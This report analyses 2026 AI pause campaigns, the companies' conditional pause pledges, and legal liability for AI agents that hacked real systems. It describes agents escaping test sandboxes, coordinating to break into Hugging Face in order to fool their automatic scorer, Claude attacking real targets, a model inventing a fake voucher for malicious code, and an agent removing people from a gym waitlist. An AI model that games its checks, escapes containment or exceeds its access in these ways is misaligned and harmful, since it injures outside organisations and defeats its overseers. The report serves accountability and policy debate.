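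The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that every state and company would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that nobody could enforce a pause against a powerful government even if inspectors caught it cheating. But under a conditional pause, the others can respond to cheating by resuming their own work. The objection is much stronger if a few months of secret training could give a cheater a lead that nobody could close.

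Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places the companies in the second case, the prisoner's dilemma. Its evidence is that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That is true in both tables, which differ only in whether a company whose rival has stopped would rather keep going and win or stop too.

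Whether a chief executive should prefer a joint pause depends on what he thinks he would gain by winning. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the prize may be "bad for everyone involved". An executive who believes that should prefer the pause, while one who trusts his own company to control a superintelligence may prefer to win. So the executives who have warned most loudly about extinction ought to find it easiest to promise to pause if the others do.

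### What a refusal would reveal

If a chief executive says that only his rivals keep him from stopping, but refuses to promise to stop if they do, his rivals can't be the whole reason. He may want the profits, trust his own safeguards or think the benefits justify the risk. He can defend any of these positions, but he would have to do so openly instead of just pointing to the competition.

There are also more innocent reasons to refuse. The demand does not define a "major" lab or specify how long the pause would last. Lawyers may worry about competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. And Anthropic had just been embarrassed by withdrawing an earlier pledge. An executive therefore reveals little by ignoring the marchers' demand, and would reveal more by turning down a carefully drafted promise that dealt with these problems.

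Making the promise would reveal even less, because a company that intended to cheat would make it too.

### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

A hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that his client would have found someone else. Even if that were true, the victim's family would have the same complaint against him. Likewise, van de Poel and Sand were inclined to hold all three polluters in the poisoned lake example responsible, although none could have saved the lake alone.

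The developers have a better case than the killer, because they claim that someone *worse* would do it if they didn't. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job developing them and learns that if he refuses, it will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, will probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought utilitarians reached this answer too easily, because it matters to George that he would be the one making the weapons.

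Many people would still forgive George for taking the job if he actually slowed the work down. The same condition applies to an AI company, so the comparison with George fails if the company's models push its rivals to move faster.

George also cannot make a deal with the other chemist. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis know one another, and each can offer to stop if the others do. An executive who makes that offer and gets no answer can fairly claim that the others left him no choice. A company that never makes the offer helps maintain the situation it relies on, because its rivals cite it as their own reason for carrying on.

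### How the companies answered

Anthropic came closer than any other company to making the promise, in a June 2026 post called *When AI builds itself*, which Sloan quotes at length. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. If there were systems for verifying that others had stopped, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers near the frontier did the same.

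ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, dismissed this as deliberately vague in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. It pointed to a CNN interview in which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said of the technology, "We're going to keep building it." It was no more impressed with OpenAI's proposal for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article thought ControlAI had been too harsh, because Clark had made at least one concrete commitment, to organise discussions about coordination and publish the results.

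Trazzi objected that expecting to do something is not committing to do it. He is right. Anthropic's sentence would also let the company slow down instead of stopping, and it applies only once someone has built the systems for checking. Still, the marchers also wanted a "credible" pause. If Anthropic replaced "expect" with "promise" and dropped "slow down or", it would meet most of their demand.

In late July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 by 30 July. The employees wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down, and they asked Washington to support an international framework for labs to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted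 tools that could verify a slowdown and bind every company to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

"It is their company," wrote the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky. "They could just stop." The employees had already explained why a company might not want to stop alone. Sinofsky's argument would have been stronger if he had said that each company could just promise to pause if the others did. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. That objection applies to a slowdown by American companies alone, but not to the conditional pause, under which nobody has to stop until the Chinese labs do.

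Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the whole idea. He said the discussion was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web. This was the most direct answer the marchers got. He thought continuing was right, not that his rivals forced him to, so a critic has to argue with him about the danger. His refusal also mattered to the other companies, because a promise to stop if every major lab stops does not bind anyone while Meta carries on. Stop The AI Race had not addressed any of its event pages to him.

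On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to agree "immediately" on a framework for slowing down together, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. Little more than a month earlier, AI company employees had asked politicians to act.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If OpenAI does keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, its critics will be able to quote his statement against it.

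On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the proposal on outside evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Musk posted, "Dario is right."

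None of this met the marchers' demand, because nobody promised to stop if the others stopped. The commitment on evaluators is still useful, because people working inside a company are more likely to notice a secret training run, and companies that are tempted to cheat will not trust one another without that kind of check. Altman's reply also gives some support to Trazzi's theory, since one company made a public commitment and a rival matched it without any law requiring it.

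The executives had good reason to involve governments, because Anthropic can't make Meta or a Chinese company stop. But a chief executive doesn't need a government's permission to say what his own company would do if the others stopped.

### The turn to a US–China treaty

Since Washington had not answered Amodei and Altman, Trazzi turned to government too, in his case the city of San Francisco. He called a march for 17 September from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall, where he wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. This was an odd request, because a local ban would have stopped companies in San Francisco while their competitors elsewhere carried on, and his conditional pause was designed to avoid that kind of one-sided halt.

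Protesters at the 14 November rallies had a more suitable target in Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet the following Thursday at a summit in Shenzhen. The protesters wanted them to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, and MIRI had already drafted one. In San Francisco they still gathered outside OpenAI, although only the two presidents could grant their demand.

One of the protesters, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, explained in Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China gets ahead. Anthropic had given almost the same explanation in February for dropping its pledge.

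If Davis is right, the companies are less to blame for racing than Stop The AI Race suggested in February, when its early event page called Amodei's reasoning "reckless". More of the blame would fall on governments that could end the race but don't. Clémence Peyrot, who runs the French group Pause IA, wanted a treaty for a different reason. "We cannot trust companies to guarantee our safety," she told AFP. In her view, the companies are still at fault, but a promise from them, which the marchers had spent most of the year asking for, would not be worth much.

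The companies could still be to blame for what happens to the treaty. Altman and Amodei have both asked governments to help slow the race. If their lobbyists then opposed an agreement to slow it, neither man could say that only his competitors had kept him from stopping.

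## Using the AI break-ins of 2026 as evidence against the companies

When it put Google DeepMind on mock trial in June 2025, PauseAI conceded that the models of the time weren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. Campaigners could accuse a company of breaking a promise or risking everyone's future, but they had no break-in to cite as evidence. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have got past their security or otherwise affected their websites, according to *AI agents are going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

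Campaigners now accuse companies of wrongs already committed. *Tell Lawmakers*, a petition from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, blames "real harms" on flaws in how companies contain and reward their experimental agents. To support this accusation, campaigners only have to show that the break-ins were the companies' fault, but to justify a pause they also have to show that better containment alone could not have solved the problem.

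### Krueger's charge of endangerment

David Krueger, the AI researcher who later supported Wynd Kaufmyn at her trial, accused the companies of a crime before the first known break-in. In *Rogue AI is already here*, which Fortune published on 27 March, Krueger (2026) took his evidence from three weeks of news. One AI agent had published an attack on a software engineer who rejected its code. Another had deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk while she told it to stop. A third, in China, had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

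Krueger argues that creating AI systems that could go rogue and kill people "constitutes endangerment" because nobody knows how to make these systems safe. Since endangerment is a crime, he wants it to be possible to prosecute anyone who builds such systems or encourages them to go rogue. He also rejects the excuse that everyone else is doing it.

Krueger is right that a prosecutor wouldn't need a victim. Under the Model Penal Code, someone commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury. But the prosecutor would have to show that kind of danger, and nobody nearly died in any of Krueger's three examples. To argue that AI systems could kill, he relies on laboratory tests in which, he says, Anthropic's researchers found AI systems willing to kill to survive, and on the lack of any reliable way to prevent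 such behaviour outside the laboratory. A defence lawyer would ask which test had shown that the accused company's model posed a substantial risk to anyone's life.

The break-ins have the same limitation as evidence. They support Krueger's claim that developers can lose control of their systems, but a stolen password is weak evidence that losing control would lead to deaths.

### What happened at Hugging Face

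In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where AI developers share models and data, during a test of how well the agents could hack. An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer by itself, and OpenAI was running a great many at once. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, and was relying on a closed environment to keep them off the internet.

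The agents had already got out once. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages on an internal software server and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Moved through the research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
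| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server, which they had taken control of | Took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated another alert, made the connection and disclosed it |

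Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI staff did not realise that their models had escaped a second time until they learned of the announcement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also broke into OpenAI, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

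Three outside researchers investigated why. Two work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They had already cheated to get the answers they needed to submit, but believed the automatic scorer would check how they had found them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

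Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then joined in. A few refused, and one of them called what the others were doing "clearly unethical".

OpenAI had partly taught its agents to behave like this. In a training run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI gave a high score to an agent that had broken into the test system and copied the program it was meant to recreate. The software-repair company's scoring had the same flaw.

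Wijk and colleagues took no payment and saw over a thousand transcripts. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, the company could redact non-public information, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. They also did not investigate the earlier incidents in training. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand therefore comes from OpenAI.

### The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

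OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the details in his log of what he calls accidental cyberattacks (Willison 2026). Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the earliest incident dated from April. It had told Claude that the targets were simulated and that there was no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner. In one case Claude uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs, and 15 real systems ran it.

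CyberScoop reported that the models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but dismissed them, and an unreleased model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

Meta disclosed in August that a model it had told to hack into a fictional company had broken into a real one whose website had the same name. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords. Google said Gemini had stopped in each case once it worked out that the company was real.

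Google had known about this since July but disclosed it only when the Wall Street Journal asked. It said the hacks did not warrant disclosure because they had done no harm. But a company whose systems an AI has entered might want to judge for itself whether the intrusion did any harm.

### Counting felonies

A satirical website called Felony Bench counts the incidents by company. Its name mocks the benchmarks that companies use to promote their models. *AI Models Linked to 17 Autonomous Hacking Incidents During Security Tests*, a MENA Startup Digest article that credits TechCrunch, put the site's total before Google's disclosure at 17: eight each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta.

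The site counts incidents by the company that made the model, even when another organization ran the test. MENA Startup Digest describes some cases from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 19 of 122 attempts, the agents did things online that the institute had not approved. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented a second person to vouch for malicious code it wanted a volunteer to accept. The attempt failed.

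In one case on the list, which did not involve a hacking test, an Anthropic agent trying to book a gym class for its user exploited the booking software and removed the people ahead of him on the waiting list.

"Felony" is not an accurate legal description of these incidents. According to Above the Law's summary of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against hacking, a person violates it by "knowingly or intentionally" accessing a protected computer without authorisation, with a specific harmful result. Even then, some violations are only misdemeanours. The main difficulty is that an AI agent can't commit any crime. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI currently has no more duty to follow the law than a cow does.

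The joke works because several of the incidents would probably be crimes if a person did the same things on purpose. To turn the joke into an accusation, campaigners have to find a person or company at fault.

### Whether OpenAI was reckless

The Model Penal Code defines recklessness by whether a person was aware of a risk, how large and how justified the risk was, and how far the person's conduct departed from a law-abiding person's. In the Hugging Face case, the relevant risk is that agents would break into someone else's systems. OpenAI's most questionable decision was to resume the tests on 7 July.

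OpenAI clearly knew about the general risk, as it wrote in its technical report that it designed its network controls to address dangers including unauthorised outbound activity. By 7 July, its staff had also seen agents reach the internet without permission and take control of an internal server. But no one person seems to have known all of this. One team had noticed the messages in May, the on-call staff had dealt with June's alert, and the leaders who handled the overloaded server did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A prosecutor would want to add together what all these people knew. OpenAI could answer that people who each knew only part of what had happened did not consciously disregard anything.

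OpenAI could also say that nobody expected an attack on this scale. One of the outside investigators wrote a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But OpenAI's staff only had to foresee that an agent trained to hack, and able to get online, might hack something there, not that 700 agents would organise themselves.

The size of the risk depends partly on the number of agents. On 8 July OpenAI began experiments with tens of thousands of them. Suppose that it started 20,000 and that each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would escape is

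1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

These numbers are invented, but they show why the likely failure of any single agent is little comfort to a company. An agent that succeeded could also tell the others how. The possible damage was serious for Hugging Face, though tiny compared with the catastrophes campaigners usually talk about. A court could well call such a risk substantial.

OpenAI says it has to know how well a model can hack before it can design safeguards for releasing it. That is a good reason to switch off the filters that make a model refuse to hack, because they would spoil the measurement, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning and used it on much of its other work. It admits that the version it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Campaigners could add that OpenAI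 needs to measure this danger only because it keeps building models that pose it.

OpenAI has a stronger defense on the last requirement, a gross departure from reasonable care. It had tested the closed environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Before resuming, it blocked the weaknesses it had found and warned the software's supplier. The AI Security Institute, which evaluates dangerous models, gave agents open access to the internet only four days after OpenAI announced what had happened at Hugging Face. If careful experts do this, OpenAI's conduct looks less unusual, though a whole field can be careless. But OpenAI restarted the tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning, two days after discovering that agents had taken over its server.

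OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post says they "should have". "Should have" comes close to admitting negligence, which the evidence supports fairly well. Recklessness is harder to establish, because a prosecutor would have to show that someone with the power to stop the tests saw the danger to outsiders and went ahead.

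### Misconfigured tests and a contractor's error

Anthropic, Meta and Google, unlike OpenAI, traced their incidents to misconfigured tests that gave the models internet access. The same contractor, Irregular, was involved in all of these incidents and in a separate one with an OpenAI model. Irregular had "essentially left the door open", according to Semafor.

An error by one contractor is less alarming than four companies independently making the same mistake, and it helps explain what the models did. Anthropic had told Claude that everything it could reach was part of an exercise. If a locksmith picks a lock because someone told him the house was a film set, most of the blame belongs to the person who told him.

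But "misconfiguration" only describes how the models got online, not whether anyone took reasonable care to keep them off. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert, told Semafor that ensuring models can't reach the internet during such tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Anthropic could have tried loading a web page from inside the test environment before telling Claude there was no internet. It did not find the April incident until late July, although it already had a reason to look. According to KQED, a researcher in April challenged an early version of Mythos to get out of an isolated system, and the model got out and then found its own way to the wider internet.

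A company also remains responsible for dangerous work when it hires someone else to do it. If a demolition firm's subcontractor drops a wall on the street, people will blame the subcontractor but also ask what the firm did to supervise him. These incidents look like negligence even though nobody wanted them.

Security experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) mostly blamed people. One called the incidents "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". This view puts the companies at fault, even though it sounds like a defence of AI against the campaigners. The Stochastic Parrots researchers made much the same point in 2023, when they insisted that builders are accountable for what their systems do.

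Blaming the break-ins on poor security also weakens the case for a pause, because companies can fix their security without stopping training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested that controlling these outbreaks is likely "as simple as engineering", according to Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*. Campaigners who want training to stop need to argue instead that the agents did things their developers did not want and do not know how to prevent. A company could then invoke Matthias's "responsibility gap" to deny blame. Krueger avoids this problem by blaming the company for building the agents in the first place.

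The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence for both explanations. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure in the same kind of test when it gave them the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That suggests ordinary safeguards help a lot. But the agents had deliberately worked around a restriction, and some wrote that they shouldn't. A company also can't keep its agents offline forever if it wants to sell them for online tasks, such as booking a gym class.

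### Published warnings as proof of knowledge

General warnings, such as the 2023 statement on extinction, are weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew what its agents were doing on a software server three years later.

The companies' reports on the break-ins are much more specific, and they will matter more after the next break-in. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and wrote that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". In a later assessment, Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulation of one of its incidents. It found that they behaved harmfully much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still "at concerning rates". The models behaved this way only after writing that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real targets. Even so, Anthropic could hardly claim to be surprised if one of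 them broke into a real company.

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, the law firm Alston & Bird told companies in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) that autonomous agents now create "foreseeable legal exposure". A company that repeated the test without changing anything would now be much easier to accuse of recklessness.

OpenAI paused some training in response, and it now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. In September another agent escaped through a different gap, and OpenAI paused again. The second escape counts against OpenAI's control of its models, but its responses are fairly good evidence that it was not ignoring the risk.

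A company that expects its disclosures to be used as evidence in court may prefer to say as little as Google did. A law could require companies to report, but California's applies only to safety incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

### The gap between the act and the fault

Most serious crimes require the same person to commit a forbidden act and have a guilty state of mind. At Hugging Face, the agents broke in, not the people who decided to resume the tests, and the law does not recognise the agents as having minds.

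Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company might be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an AI agent does the hacking. The longer text of *AI Gone Rogue* on Mondaq notes that one clause of the Act already has a recklessness standard. A company that deliberately disabled safeguards while keeping an outside connection open could face prosecution under that clause, and victims might be able to sue.

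This clause is less useful to a prosecutor than it sounds. It covers reckless damage, but only when the damage results from intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to access Hugging Face's servers.

The law usually holds a company responsible by attributing an employee's act and state of mind to it. Darryl Slabe, an AI liability researcher who has worked as a lawyer, notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) that American law holds a company responsible for what its employees do on the job for its benefit, while English law looks to its senior managers. Both approaches are difficult to apply to an AI agent, which is neither an employee nor a senior manager.

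The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls and benefits from it. A court would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that patterns may be hard to prove, and that this approach ignores how careful the company was.

Officials are using existing laws. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law, which legislators did not design for runaway hacking agents.

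### Slabe's offence and Weil's strict liability

Slabe proposes making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent its AI from causing harm. He bases the offence on a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The AI's conduct would count as the criminal act, and the company would be at fault for not taking precautions.

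Gabriel Weil, as Slabe summarises him, wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI development, as they do to keeping wild animals. The keeper of an escaped tiger has to pay for the harm it does, however good his fence was.

| | Slabe's offence | Weil's strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | A prosecutor | Whoever suffered the harm |
| What they must prove | The AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and the company developed and deployed it | The company's AI system caused the harm |
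| Whether taking care is a defence | Yes, if the company proves it took reasonable precautions | No |
| What the company faces | A criminal conviction and court orders | Damages |

Neither would require proof that an executive knew about the danger, or an answer to whether an AI can intend something. They would also avoid the argument over how likely extinction is, because the harm would already have happened.

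Slabe's prosecutor would have a fairly easy start in the Hugging Face case, because Slabe's definition of deployment includes a company's internal use of its own system. OpenAI could not object that it had never released the model, and would then have to explain why it had left its monitoring off. Other cases would be harder. Anthropic developed Mythos 5, but the AI Security Institute was running it, so a court might decide that the institute had deployed it. Also, if legislators set the threshold high, the least damaging intrusions would not count.

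Weil's rule would be simpler to apply but depends on a victim who wants to sue. Hugging Face didn't want to, and instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that relies on the rest of the industry. Hugging Face may have recovered its costs privately, but a private settlement would not establish publicly whether OpenAI did wrong. A prosecutor could bring that question to court without Hugging Face's agreement.

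Slabe supports strict liability for some purposes but not for criminal punishment. He argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses and discourage useful work. A campaigner who thinks nobody should be doing this work will not be persuaded. She might also worry that his defence would let a company avoid conviction if it took every precaution experts considered reasonable but still built a system that killed people.

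Both proposals let a company go on training more capable models. Slabe writes that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about." Under Weil's rule, a company could continue as long as it was willing to pay for the damage. That liability might deter some training, especially if insurers refused to cover it, but the company would still decide. Neither proposal could do anything about a catastrophe that left nobody to prosecute or sue, the case Max Tegmark put to Dean Ball.

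Krueger's charge is different because a prosecutor could bring it before anyone was hurt, and a developer could avoid it only by not building the system. Slabe comes closest to this with a court order that would make a convicted company withdraw a model, but its competitors could carry on.

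## What effect the campaigns have had

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed training new models, and members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Campaigners had been asking for measures like these since 2023, but it is unclear how much they contributed. AI agents had also broken into other people's computers that year, and those break-ins might have led to the same measures without the campaigns.

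The best evidence that a campaign changed what a company did would be internal documents or testimony showing that the pressure affected the decision. The timing of the change is not enough. Without documents or testimony, the case is stronger if the company did what campaigners had asked for and companies they didn't target behaved differently. A bill that borrows a campaign's demands is better evidence of influence than one that only comes after a protest. To measure a campaign's effect on public opinion, researchers need to ask the same question before and after it, or run an experiment.

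### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explained why the company had halted some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, covered a second halt, in September. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data.

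| Company and date | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, by 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The attack, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking |
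| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model had got limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | It wanted to get better at flagging misuse |

These halts were narrower than some headlines suggested. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described OpenAI as pausing "frontier training efforts", but the company continued smaller training runs in August. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

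OpenAI's August announcement does not mention a letter, a march or a campaigner. The dates also suggest that the break-in at Hugging Face mattered more than the campaigns. On 11 July, marchers set off from OpenAI's office to demand a conditional pause, and OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI began stopping work later that month, once it had found out about the attack, and not because of the march. Anyone who credits the campaigns would have to explain why OpenAI kept training through more than three years of letters, blockades and protests, then stopped immediately after the attack.

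Still, OpenAI was under other pressure by then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported increased scrutiny of all the frontier labs, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) mentioned in its headline that Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. In September Sam Altman told his staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked his caution to warnings from former researchers, resignations and news of escaped agents. This is Siddiqui's explanation, not Altman's, and it credits insiders more than protesters. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, so it may have had less to lose than usual by slowing down.

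Anthropic's delay is more likely to have been an effect of campaigning, because Amodei said no security incident had caused it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that the company acted proactively. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had written that building AI "too fast is reckless", using the campaigners' word. But the first reason he gave there for slowing down was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer, which he could see for himself.

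The marchers had asked Anthropic to promise to stop if everyone else stopped. Anthropic instead delayed one stage of training for six weeks, whatever its rivals did. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic had dropped a promise in February on the grounds that stopping alone made no sense, but by November it was partly stopping alone.

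Commercial motives are possible too. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by going public, so the company could afford to wait. Amodei also asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that rules like those Amodei proposed would let the leading companies shut out everyone behind them.

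Protesters had also marched on Google's offices in London and San Francisco, and Google's agents had broken into other companies' systems, though with less damage. Yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This is weak evidence that protests outside a company's offices are not enough to slow it down, since Google differs from OpenAI in many other ways.

Campaigners may have more influence through the companies' employees, in ways that would be hard to trace. Amodei, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies almost always become "much more interested" in a responsible practice when recruits who turned them down for Anthropic cite that practice as the reason. An engineer who has heard the campaigners' arguments could have the same effect on her managers without mentioning where she heard them. Executives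 also have a reason not to credit protesters, who would take it as encouragement.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders, a senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

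The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which covers models whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 had passed that threshold by 2023. During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model, so companies could apparently keep selling the models they had already released but not improve them. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", under which the government would dissolve a company that broke the ban.

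Sanders and Casar have already changed their definition of superintelligence once. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Models already on sale arguably met that definition. By 23 September the definition covered only AI that exceeds people across most domains, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Dean Ball had warned a year earlier that a vaguely worded ban might forbid useful systems, and the first definition shows how easily that could happen.

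The two sponsors repeat the campaigners' accusation almost word for word, saying they want to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying that the companies' leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology". Campaigners have used executives' warnings in the same way since 2023. But Sanders added that it was irresponsible "for society to allow them" to continue, which spreads the blame more widely. Casar complained more specifically that the executives had failed to answer most of his questions after he led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins.

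Sanders's office gave the break-ins as the reason for the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. They probably explain why he announced it in September, but less of what is in it. If he had been worried only about agents escaping from tests, he could have proposed rules for tests. The bill contains measures that campaigners had been demanding for years: a ban on superintelligence, a pause until regulators have written rules, and international agreements to extend the ban. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that politicians often don't take up a proposal until a crisis gives them a reason to. If that happened here, the campaigns and the break-ins both contributed.

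There is some sign of direct contact. A photograph in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows Sanders speaking on 15 September at a conference called the Pro-Human Assembly. But he had announced the bill 12 days earlier, so the conference can't have given him the idea. Employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

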